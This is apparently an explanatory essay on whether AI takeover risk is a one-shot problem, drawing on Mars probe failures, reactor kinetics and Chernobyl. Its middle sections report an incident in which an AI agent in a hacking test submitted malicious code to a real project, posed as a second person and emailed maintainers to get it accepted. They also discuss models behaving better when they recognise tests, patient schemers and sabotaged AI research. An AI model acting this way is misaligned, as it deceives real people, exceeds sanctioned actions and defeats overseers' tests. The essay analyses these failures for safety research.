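| 1970s | 11 | 3 |
| 1980s | 2 | 0 |
| 1990s | 7 | 2 |
| 2000s | 6 | 6 |
| 2010s | 6 | 5 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 |

A quarter of the missions launched before 2000 succeeded, compared with 14 of the 15 launched since then, although two small landers that travelled with successful orbiters were lost. Experience doesn't explain all of the improvement, because many early losses were Soviet probes whose rockets failed, and later spacecraft had far better computers. Progress also wasn't steady, and in 1999 NASA lost two more Mars missions. One of them, Mars Climate Orbiter, flew into the atmosphere because of a navigation error, according to *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, given to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

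Cubesats are small satellites built from standard ten-centimetre units, often with off-the-shelf parts. Early ones failed often. Stephen Jacklin's NASA review of small satellites of all kinds launched from 2000 to 2016 found that about 24% were total mission failures, not counting those lost with their rockets. Many cubesat teams were university groups building their first satellite. Standard parts didn't make up for inexperience in assembling a satellite and testing it as a whole, but they kept costs low enough for a team to try again after a failure.

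AI developers have the equivalent of these flights for everyday use, because millions of conversations show them how a chatbot behaves with customers. But the before-and-after argument is about a condition that doesn't occur in any of those conversations.

### The condition that nobody can sample

If a model gets through n independent test situations without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate in situations of that kind is below about 3/n. For 1,000 clean runs, that limit is about 0.3%. The mix of situations may be different in real use, but if no situation is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. If c is 20, the limit rises from 0.3% to 6%, which is much weaker but still useful. If a situation that arises in use never occurs in testing, no value of c is large enough, and the clean runs put no limit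 on the failure rate in that situation.

Yudkowsky overstates the general point when he writes that a distribution shift removes every mathematical guarantee, because a limited shift only weakens the guarantee. But the shift he has in mind is unlimited, since no safe test can include a real chance for an AI to take over.

This is the difficulty with Bob, the mock dictator whom the townspeople could still overrule. *Irretrievability* gives two variations on this example. In one, somebody tests whether a person can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. The borrower is the same person both times, but a patient thief can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. In the other, the philosophers of a Greek city watch a boy to see whether he would make a trustworthy dictator. The boy knows they are watching, and he will have a different brain by the time he takes office.

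These examples involve two separate shifts that need different remedies. For the borrower's calculation, testers can try to make the test indistinguishable from the real situation. For the boy's growth, they need to understand how his mind will develop, which they can't learn from a more convincing test.

If an honest borrower and a patient thief are both certain to repay ten dollars, repayment shouldn't make the lender think the borrower is any more or less likely to be a thief. By the same argument, a clean test result isn't evidence for or against an AI being a patient schemer. Yudkowsky and Soares need their other arguments, about how training shapes goals, to show that an AI is likely to be one.

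### A test that reached real people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might misbehave. AISI considers testing for misbehaviour a much harder scientific problem. No single run can show that a model won't misbehave, whereas one success is enough to show that it has a dangerous ability.

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests of AI agents' hacking skill went wrong. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, and staff had disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted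 for 17 of these actions. Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted the change. It then created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse the first, and sent targeted emails to persuade people to accept the code. The project's maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person, the legal news site Out-Law reported. Anthropic later called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

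AISI wasn't sure how far Mythos 5 had understood that these people were real. Its researchers replayed the scenario and published their findings in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when they told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet it often said that attacking would be harmful when they asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and more often said that they were being tested.

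The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought it was in an exercise. The replays count against this, because the added information should then have made it attack less, but they don't exclude it. Mythos 5 may not have believed what it was told, since testers do give models false information about their surroundings, sometimes by accident. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet.

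The model's answers about harm are easier to interpret. Anyone who used them to predict its behavior would have expected fewer attacks than occurred in the replays. Interviewing the model is also a test, and its conditions differ from those of a long task with a goal.

Anthropic may well have made the newer models safer, but their lower attack rate in tests can't establish that, because they are also getting better at noticing tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model attacks in 10% of runs, and a new model has the same inclinations but recognises half of the runs as tests and behaves well in those. The new model's measured rate would be 5%, but in real use it would attack as often as the old one. Researchers can look separately at the runs in which a model gives no sign of suspicion, although a model may suspect a test without saying so.

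Disguising tests better helps to some extent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the models studied could reliably tell apart from real use. This makes tests more like everyday work, but not more like a real chance to take over.

According to the mock-dictator argument, an AI might behave well while it is observed and badly once it has power. Mythos 5 behaved badly during a test, while people could still stop it, so in this case the test did reveal a problem. But the analogy assumes that the townspeople are watching Bob, and AISI's staff weren't watching Mythos 5 closely at the time. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies.

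### How much carries over from weaker AIs

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs but doubts that they will learn enough. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments on *Irretrievability* that preparatory work can substantially lower the risk. He had argued some years earlier that AIs may start to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give researchers a chance to find the problem and test remedies. Kraus's doubt about a clean break between safe and dangerous AIs also supports Marks's view.

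The AISI incident fits what Marks describes. Mythos 5's deception failed, and researchers could then replay it and compare it with the behaviour of other models. The incident also gives Kraus some support, because Mythos 5 could have harmed strangers even though it was nowhere near able to overthrow humanity. At least some failures fall between harmless and fatal, and developers are learning from them.

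Yudkowsky replies that a gradual process can still be fatal. The German army crossed the French border in 1940 one battalion at a time, and France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the last. Mars Observer is a better example. Its leak developed slowly over eleven months but gave no warning because, as a commenter on his essay notes, the probe had no sensor to detect it.

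With AI, it isn't clear what to measure. AISI counted how often various models tried to cheat in its hacking tests. Every model did so some of the time, but the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI's explanation is that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, researchers can't predict how the next model will behave by extrapolating from weaker ones. But developers can change how they train a model, so the finding is also a reason to think that preparatory work can help.

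Another commenter suggests that an attempt is more of a "first" try the less it resembles all earlier tries combined. On that view, the number of weaker AIs already built matters less than how similar they are to the one that could take over. Some lessons should still apply even if the stronger AI is very different. For example, staff who have learned to monitor an agent's internet traffic can keep doing so with a stronger agent. A measured rate of good behaviour is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on the model's goals and its expectations about what it could do without being caught or stopped.

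Many researchers hope to hand much of the later safety work to AIs, which makes it harder to identify the critical attempt. Developers might have to rely on an AI's research well before anyone would call the AI a superintelligence. If that research contained subtle errors or sabotage, developers could make the decisive mistake while the AI was still too weak to take over.

A further comment on the essay gives the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off smaller explosions first wouldn't have made the test any safer, because none of them would have come close to the temperatures in question. The example is extreme because nothing happens below the threshold, whereas AIs do misbehave well below the level at which they could take over. But an attempt at takeover might have a threshold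 of this kind even if AIs' abilities grow smoothly, because an AI that reasons about its chances has no reason to try until it expects to succeed. Critics who argue from smooth progress need to explain why that wouldn't happen, or why people would notice such an AI while it waited.

### What the engineers knew

The physicists calculated that if the atmosphere ignited, the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, so the fire would die out. They could do this because they knew the physical laws involved, and those laws hold at temperatures that nobody has yet produced in a test.

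The Mars Observer engineers had equally good theory available. After the loss, scientists used the chemistry of the propellants and the strength of hot titanium to estimate how little oxidiser it would take to burst the pipe. The engineers knew the spacecraft less well than the physics. Nobody had fitted temperature sensors to the pipes and valves where the oxidiser probably collected. In September 1993 JPL tried to switch on a small separate beacon to check whether the craft was intact. Nobody realised until the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board was writing its report that earlier commands would have put the craft into a mode in which the beacon couldn't come on.

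AI researchers are in nearly the opposite position. They have a complete copy of the machine and can record everything it writes. They can also run the same situation hundreds of times with a single sentence changed, as AISI did and no investigator could do with Mars Observer. Yudkowsky is right that AI developers lack a theory of why their methods work, but his comparison to medieval alchemists is too harsh on people who can run controlled experiments of this quality and can already read some of what a model represents internally. AISI had the full record of what Mythos 5 did and still couldn't establish whether the model had believed that its targets were real. No existing method could reliably determine from the weights how the model would respond to being told that they were real, so the researchers had to run the scenario again, which they can do only when a scenario is safe to run.

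## How delayed neutrons keep a reactor controllable

A nuclear reactor poses almost the opposite problem to a space probe. Its operators can measure it continuously and adjust it at any moment, but the reaction can, in principle, grow thousands of times stronger before anyone can intervene. In practice it rarely does, because a small share of the neutrons that sustain the reaction arrive several seconds late. Yudkowsky and Soares use the reactor as their example of a process that is both fast and easy to push too far.

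### The chain reaction

Most reactors get their energy from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two smaller nuclei, a process called fission. Each fission releases energy and an average of about 2.4 new neutrons. If some of these neutrons split more nuclei, they create a chain reaction.

Many neutrons never cause a fission. Some leak out of the reactor, and steel, water or uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs others. New neutrons also move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material such as water or graphite that slows neutrons down as they bounce off its atoms. *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019), a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives an example that starts with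 1,400 fast neutrons. A few early fissions raise the number to 1,540. Some neutrons then leak out and others are absorbed as they slow down, which leaves 1,340. The fuel absorbs 696 of those, and the fissions they cause release 1,400 new neutrons.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions caused by each fission. In the IAEA's example k is exactly 1, so the reaction continues at a steady rate. Engineers call this state critical, and it is the normal state of a working reactor.

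When k is below 1, every chain dies out, but a pile of uranium still contains some neutrons because a few nuclei split by themselves and start new chains. If S neutrons enter this way in each generation, the population settles at S/(1 − k). With S = 100, that is 500 neutrons at k = 0.8, 1,000 at k = 0.9 and 10,000 at k = 0.99. When k is above 1, the population grows from N₀ to N₀kⁿ in n generations, and it keeps growing until something brings k down.

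Somebody who stacked uranium without knowing this would be reassured to see each addition raise the radioactivity to a new stable level, until one addition made it climb without stopping. A physicist who knows the formula can use measurements on harmless piles to work out where the threshold lies before reaching it, because the inverse of the neutron count falls in proportion to 1 − k.

### Why the delay matters

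More than 99% of the neutrons from fission are prompt neutrons, which emerge within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Slowing down and causing another fission takes them much longer, around 0.0001 seconds. If every neutron were prompt, the power after t seconds would be

P(t) = P₀ e^((k − 1)t/l)

where P₀ is the power at the start, l is the average time between generations, and e is the constant 2.718. Suppose that k is 1.001, so that each generation is only a tenth of a percent larger than the last. With l = 0.0001, the exponent after one second is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, works through this case and also tries a generation time about twice as long. Power then grows 117 times in a second, which is still far too fast to control.

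The other 0.65% or so of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed. They come from unstable fragments of split nuclei, which have to decay before they release a neutron. One fragment, bromine-87, has a half-life of about 56 seconds, while others decay in well under a second. The average delay is about 12.6 seconds.

Write β for the delayed share, 0.0065, and d for the average delay. The average time between generations, counting both kinds of neutron, is then

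(1 − β)l + βd = 0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.6 ≈ 0.082 seconds

which is about 800 times longer than for prompt neutrons alone. Dividing by k − 1 gives the reactor period, the time that power takes to grow by a factor of e. At k = 1.001 this comes to 82 seconds.

That shortcut gives the right scale but slightly overestimates the period. A better formula uses reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is almost equal to k − 1 when k is close to 1. The period T is

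T = l/ρ + (β − ρ)d/ρ

The first term is 0.1 seconds and the second is about 69 seconds, so the power grows by a factor of e in roughly 70 seconds. The quantity β − ρ appears because delayed neutrons only have to make up the shortfall left by prompt neutrons. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons from each fission cause, on average, 1.001 × 0.9935 = 0.9945 new fissions. The chain reaction would die out with prompt neutrons alone, so it can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive.

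If k rises suddenly, the power first jumps by a factor of β/(β − ρ), here about 1.18, within a fraction of a second, and then climbs slowly. The period describes only the slow climb. One second after k goes from 1 to 1.001, the power is about 20% higher.

This slow climb gives machinery time to work. Control rods contain materials such as boron that absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the reactor lowers k. In one of the IAEA's simulated shutdowns, the rods take four seconds to go in. Over four seconds, the slow climb adds about 6% to the power. With prompt neutrons alone, the power would multiply by e⁴⁰, an 18-digit number, if the reactor were not destroyed long before then.

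In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi relied on the delay when his team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that he took k to 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. The formula above predicts a doubling time of about a minute and a half, which is reasonably close for such a simple model.

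### Prompt criticality

A reactor becomes prompt critical when prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. This happens when k(1 − β) = 1, which for uranium-235 is a k of about 1.0065. Above that value, the reaction no longer depends on delayed neutrons and can grow too fast for control rods to stop.

The table gives the reactor period for several values of k, using the same l, β and d as before and assuming nothing slows the growth. The last two rows use a fuller equation, ρ = l/T + β/(1 + T/d), because the formula above is inaccurate close to prompt criticality.

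| k | Time for power to grow by a factor of e |
|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 13 minutes |
| 1.001 | 70 seconds |
| 1.003 | 15 seconds |
| 1.005 | 4 seconds |
| 1.006 | 1.3 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.03 seconds |

The period shrinks smoothly through 1.0065. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, makes the same point and warns that a reactor is likely to suffer damage if it even approaches prompt criticality. Past that point, power could rise by several thousand percent in under a second. Engineers measure reactivity against this limit in "dollars", with one dollar equal to β, and in normal operation they never let a power reactor get close to one dollar.

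In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the margin more dramatically, writing that a reactor "explodes" if it goes 0.65% past the point where it becomes useful. That is a sensible warning for most power reactors, but crossing the margin doesn't always cause an explosion. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical to produce short pulses, according to another IAEA training text. The special fuel lowers k so strongly as it heats up that each pulse ends by itself. When an ordinary reactor runs away, heat and steam pressure usually wreck the core and stop the reaction long before it could release anything like the energy of an atomic bomb.

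The account also does not clearly distinguish k from power. A reactor at k = 1 can run steadily at one watt or at three billion watts. To raise its power, operators let k go slightly above 1, wait, and bring it back to 1. So although the margin in k is narrow, a power station at full output is not necessarily any closer to prompt criticality than Fermi's pile, which produced almost no power.

The margin shrinks as fuel ages, because some uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239, which produces only about a third as many delayed neutrons as uranium-235. In the IAEA's example, β falls from 0.70% with fresh fuel to 0.54% at the end of the fuel's life.

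### How a rise in power changes k

So far k has been a fixed number, but in a running reactor it changes with temperature, steam and the products of earlier fissions. These changes are feedbacks, because power affects k and k then affects power. A negative feedback damps a rise in power and a positive one amplifies it.

The quickest important feedback comes from the temperature of the fuel. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons most strongly at certain speeds. When the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate more, which widens the range of neutron speeds at which absorption is likely. The uranium-238 then absorbs more neutrons without fissioning, and k falls. This widening, called Doppler broadening, starts as soon as the fuel gets hotter, before any heat has reached the water. If k dropped by 0.00003 for each degree, warming the fuel by about 33 degrees would cancel an accidental rise in k from 1 to 1.001,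 without anyone touching the controls.

Steam bubbles can lower or raise k. In most water-cooled reactors the water is also the moderator. Bubbles replace some of it, so fewer neutrons slow down enough to split uranium-235 and k falls. But water also absorbs some neutrons. In a reactor that has more moderator than it needs, or that relies mostly on graphite to slow neutrons, the drop in absorption can outweigh the loss of moderation. Boiling then raises k, which raises the power and causes more boiling. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had this weakness.

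Xenon-135 changes k over hours. It absorbs neutrons so strongly that engineers call it a poison. About 95% of it comes from the decay of another fission product, iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.6 hours. At steady power, neutrons destroy about 80% of the xenon and the rest decays. If operators reduce the power, fewer neutrons destroy xenon, while iodine made at the earlier power keeps producing more. The xenon builds up for several hours and lowers k, sometimes so far that the reactor can't restart until the xenon has decayed. If operators increase the power, the extra neutrons destroy xenon faster than new xenon forms, which raises k further.

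To predict how the reactor will respond, operators therefore need to know both its present power and what it was doing several hours ago. That history is easy to overlook because its effects don't show on a power gauge.

### The book's list of curses

*Book Review*, a mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, also lists the book's four curses for reactors: fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications. Transformer's *Book Review* is less favourable and calls the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl misplaced.

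The physics supports the list, though the complaint about the popular book's pacing is fair. Prompt neutrons make the process fast, and the margin is narrow because only 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed. A chain reaction amplifies itself whenever k is above 1, and positive feedback can then push k higher. Xenon, steam and ageing fuel add complications.

How much each of these properties matters also depends on the others. If a generation lasted a day instead of a ten-thousandth of a second, operators could go well past the margin and still have time to correct the mistake. A narrow margin would matter less if k hardly moved. But in a typical power reactor, the xenon present at full power lowers k by 2 or 3%, several times the distance between critical and prompt critical. Operators compensate by pulling out control rods or diluting the boron in the cooling water. If the xenon later burns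 off, they have to reverse those changes, or k will rise.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about unforeseen complications. They point out in the Chicago story that Fermi could have been wrong. As radioactivity grew 16,000-fold, an unknown reaction might have appeared and raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could drop in emergency cadmium, a strong neutron absorber. The radioactivity would then have doubled many times a second. A similar surprise occurred in 1954, in the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb was inert, and the bomb exploded with far more force than they had predicted.

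This is a good reason to be careful with a first experiment, but Fermi had allowed for some of the risk. He chose a k at which any ordinary change would take minutes, and he stopped before the pile produced enough heat for temperature effects or boiling to matter. His successors could then increase the power step by step and measure each feedback as it appeared.

### What reactor designers can do

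Designers can choose the sign of the main feedbacks. *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, part of US federal regulations, includes a rule on "reactor inherent protection". As quoted in MIT course slides, the rule requires the combined effect of the prompt feedbacks to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity. One way to meet it is to use slightly less moderator than would maximize k, so that k falls as the water heats up and becomes less dense. How Everything Works' *Nuclear Reactors* describes such reactors as self-regulating because they become subcritical by themselves if they overheat. This feedback needs no sensor or motor, which makes it the best protection against a process too fast for any machine to respond to.

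The next remedy is a fast shutdown, or scram, in which all the control rods go in within seconds. Another US rule requires a protection system that acts automatically, so nobody has to recognise an emergency first. Designers set the trigger well below the point where damage would begin, to allow for errors in their calculations and instruments. The number of prompt neutrons drops almost at once after a scram, but the delayed neutrons that make a reactor controllable also stop it from shutting down instantly. After the first drop, power can fall no faster than by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 80 seconds, because the longest-lived fragments are still releasing neutrons.

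The fuel stays hot even when fission has almost stopped, because its radioactive fragments keep decaying. Just after a scram, they give off about 6% of the reactor's full heat output. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. Pumps can remove this heat but need electricity, which an accident may cut off. Some designs therefore use passive cooling, which works without pumps. Water can drain into the reactor from a raised tank, or circulate by itself because hot water rises and cool water sinks. Other tanks hold pressurized water behind check valves, the type of part that probably leaked on Mars Observer, and release it when the pressure in the reactor drops. Tanks eventually run dry, so passive cooling often gives operators hours or days to restore other cooling.

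All these remedies depend on physics that engineers can measure. They know how strongly uranium-238 absorbs neutrons at each speed and how quickly each important fragment decays, so they can calculate what a feedback will do before they build the reactor. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* attributes Fermi's success mostly to this kind of knowledge. His pile had no containment building and almost none of the procedures a regulator would now demand, but he predicted which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off.

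Engineers need the same knowledge to see when a remedy will make things worse. If a main steam pipe breaks in a common type of water-cooled reactor, the cooling water can become unusually cold. The feedback that protects the reactor from overheating then raises k, because colder water is denser and slows more neutrons. In the IAEA's simulation of this accident, power climbs quickly until a scram stops it. Designers can plan for that scram because they know the direction and approximate size of the effect.

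## What happened at Chernobyl and what it teaches

A scram, or emergency shutdown, protects a reactor only if it lowers k, the neutron multiplication factor. Early on 26 April 1986, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button of reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. For the first few seconds, the control rods probably raised k instead of lowering it, and the reactor was destroyed within about 20 seconds. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

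The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) prepared the two official international accounts of the accident for the IAEA. The *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which engineers usually call INSAG-7, corrects it. INSAG-7 reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, whose members had gone through the design documents, logs and instrument records.

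### The night of the test

The operators were testing a safety feature meant to keep the reactor's cooling pumps running if the station lost its outside power supply. The designers proposed to power the pumps from the station's own turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops. A test on reactor 3 in 1982 had shown that the turbine couldn't supply suitable current for long enough, and engineers tried again with better equipment in 1984 and 1985. Reactor 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of this feature.

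The plan was to reduce the reactor's heat output from its full 3,200 megawatts (MW) to 700 MW, cut off the turbine's steam, and see how well the turbine powered the pumps as it slowed. Operators began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached 1,600 MW by 03:47. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required, but the controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to wait. The reactor stayed at about half power until 23:10.

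Operators have to pull out control rods to make up for the xenon-135 that builds up after a cut in power. The station's engineers tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which measured how much absorption the rods in the core still provided, counted in standard rods. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor below 26 rods, and had to shut it down below 15.

| Time | Heat output | Margin in rods |
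|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 MW | 31 |
| 25 April, 07:10 | 1,500 MW | 13.2 |
| 25 April, 15:20 | about 1,600 MW | 16.8 |
| 25 April, 23:10 | about 1,600 MW | 26 |
| 26 April, 01:22 | 200 MW | 8 |

The figure for 07:10 is doubtful, because the operators noted that the computer was leaving out 12 rods. Nobody in the control room knew the last figure. Engineers at another power station worked it out from a magnetic tape after the accident.

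At 00:28 on 26 April, with the reactor at about 500 MW, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to 30 MW. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why. Xenon built up further, and the operators withdrew more rods to bring the power back. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 MW and could get no higher, so they decided to run the test at that level instead of at 700 MW.

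At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators switched on two more cooling pumps, bringing the total to eight. Because so much water was flowing and the reactor was producing so little heat, the water entered the core only about 3°C below its boiling point and contained very little steam. A small rise in power could therefore create a lot of new steam near the bottom of the core.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators closed the turbine's steam valves. The turbine and the four pumps it was powering slowed. For the next 36 seconds the power did not rise, and the commission found nothing in the records that required anyone to step in. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the shutdown button. The commission couldn't find out why, but the reason may simply have been that the test was over.

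Three seconds later, instruments registered more than 530 MW and a rapid rise. In one reconstruction, output after six and a half seconds was either 31 or 64 times its starting level, depending on small differences in the assumed starting conditions. That is two to four times full power, with most of the power produced in the bottom two metres of the core. The fuel there broke up and burst the tubes around it. The enclosure could withstand the steam from two tubes bursting at once, but more than two burst. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the control rods about halfway down.

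### Two faults in the design

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design moderated by graphite and cooled by boiling water. Because of this combination, k can rise when more of the water turns to steam.

This effect depended on the state of the core. With fresh fuel, losing all the water would have lowered reactivity by about two dollars, where one dollar is the distance from critical to prompt critical. New cores contained extra fixed absorbers, and operators removed them as the fuel aged. With aged fuel and few absorbers left, losing the water would have raised reactivity by four to five dollars. The designers accepted this because they wanted as much energy as possible from the fuel.

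Withdrawing control rods also removes absorbers, so a low margin made the steam effect stronger. In normal operation, other feedbacks outweighed this effect and a rise in power still lowered k, but by the time of the test they no longer outweighed it. The operators thought they needed the margin to keep the power evenly spread through the core. According to the IAEA group, they did not know that it also affected the reactor's response to steam.

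The other fault was in the rods, each of which had a length of graphite below its absorbing section. When the absorber was out of the core, the graphite kept water from taking its place, so moving the rod had a larger effect. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite displaced the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose at the bottom of the core while the absorber lowered it at the top.

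In a small reactor the two effects might have cancelled out. But the RBMK's core was seven metres high and nearly twelve across, and that night a lot of xenon in the middle had left the upper and lower halves running almost as separate reactors, so power could rise in the lower half by itself. Nearly all of the 211 rods were out, so when they were inserted, most of them pushed water out of the bottom of the core at the same moment.

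The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully because they had to push through water in narrow channels. Calculations after the accident showed that the effect of a scram depended heavily on the rods' starting position. With a margin of 30 rods, a scram reduced reactivity strongly. With 15, the legal minimum, it removed less than one dollar of reactivity in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

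Shteynberg's commission pointed out that a reactor could reach this state without anybody breaking a rule. If an automatic system cut a reactor from full power to 200 or 300 MW while the reactor had a permitted margin of 26 rods, xenon could bring the margin below 15 within about an hour. The rules then required a shutdown, which could have destroyed the reactor.

### From operator error to design error

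In Vienna in 1986, the Soviet delegation blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff and did not mention the fault in the rods. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Western nuclear experts, who were trying to reassure their own public, endorsed this emphasis on human error. Some Western analysts then couldn't reproduce the surge from the steam effect alone, so they looked for a further cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the fault at a conference in 1987.

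In its revised account, the IAEA group withdrew several charges against the operators. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 MW or to use eight pumps. They had the chief engineer's permission to disconnect the emergency cooling, and disconnecting it made no difference to the accident. They had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the group thought this signal would have saved the reactor, but it now thought the signal might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier by inserting the same control rods.

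Other charges against the operators remained. They had run the reactor below the minimum margin and left the emergency cooling disconnected for hours after the postponement. When they couldn't reach 700 MW, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping. The group still called their critical actions "most ill judged". But psychologists who studied the staff found them no better or worse than staff at other Soviet nuclear plants, so a different crew might well have done the same.

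Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. One Soviet design institute calculated that the rods alone would not have been enough, and suggested a further disturbance, such as trouble with the pumps. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected INSAG's claim that the high flow of water had made boiling begin at the bottom of the core. He had been the plant's deputy chief engineer, so he had a personal stake in the answer. INSAG thought it hardly mattered which fault came last, since the design contained several that could have destroyed the reactor.

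### What specialists knew beforehand

The first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity in an accident on 30 November 1975. It too had been running well below a margin of 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The following year, a commission of the ministry responsible for the design called for work on the steam effect. Specialists at the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody built one before 1986. The people in charge of operating the other RBMKs never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

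In a 1980 study, the institute that had designed the reactor listed the reactor's main hazards, including the effect of a low margin on its feedbacks and the severe distortions that could develop at low power.

Engineers discovered the fault in the rods by experiment in November and December 1983, during the first start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and found it at the same time in another new reactor, Chernobyl's number 4. The Kurchatov Institute warned that a scram after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed better rods and, until those were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer told the other plants about the problem and promised changes but did not make them, and the limit never came into force. According to the IAEA group, many people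 believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* says that at least two people had independently calculated, in classified reports, how an RBMK could explode in just these circumstances. By his account, a technical fix seemed too expensive for such a small risk, so the manuals strictly prohibited those circumstances instead. But the control room did not display the margin that operators needed to see to follow the manuals. He compares the reactor to an electric car that may blow up if the driver brakes at certain battery voltages, with a warning in the manual but no voltmeter on the dashboard.

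He is right about the display. The computer that calculated the margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. A low margin didn't trigger an alarm or an automatic shutdown. His claim about the manual is weaker, because the manual did set a minimum margin of 15 rods. But it left the margin out of its list of important quantities to control, didn't mention it in the chapter on planned shutdowns, and never explained that the emergency system depended on it.

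The IAEA account only partly supports the claim about calculations. Specialists had identified both faults and warned of the danger. But Shteynberg's commission found no calculation of the complete accident, and assumed that the designers had never worked out how bad the consequences could be. Such a calculation may still have existed in a classified file. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, a Kurchatov Institute specialist named Volkov wrote to his director blaming the rods and the steam effect, which suggests that he already had a good idea of what could go wrong.

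### The written theory

Yudkowsky takes Chernobyl as a warning that good engineering may achieve little. He says the design "almost worked", since RBMKs ran for many years before one exploded. Its engineers had a theory of why it would not explode, based on physics and written down for others to read, and the control room had real handbooks. Soviet managers limited how much pessimism anyone could express, but he thinks their engineers still understood far more, and took their work far more seriously, than AI companies do. If a reactor built by such engineers could explode, developers who have no such theory of their models should expect to do worse.

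The theory did exist, but it was worse than Yudkowsky implies. The most serious accident in the designers' analysis was a burst main pipe. They calculated that as the water turned to steam, reactivity would rise by two dollars and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down, so they didn't consider how to stop it after a leak. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 gave a rise of five dollars and no shutdown. Experiments at working reactors, which began in 1973, had also shown that steam greatly increased reactivity. Nobody had calculated or measured the steam effect below half power, and the accident happened at 6% of full power.

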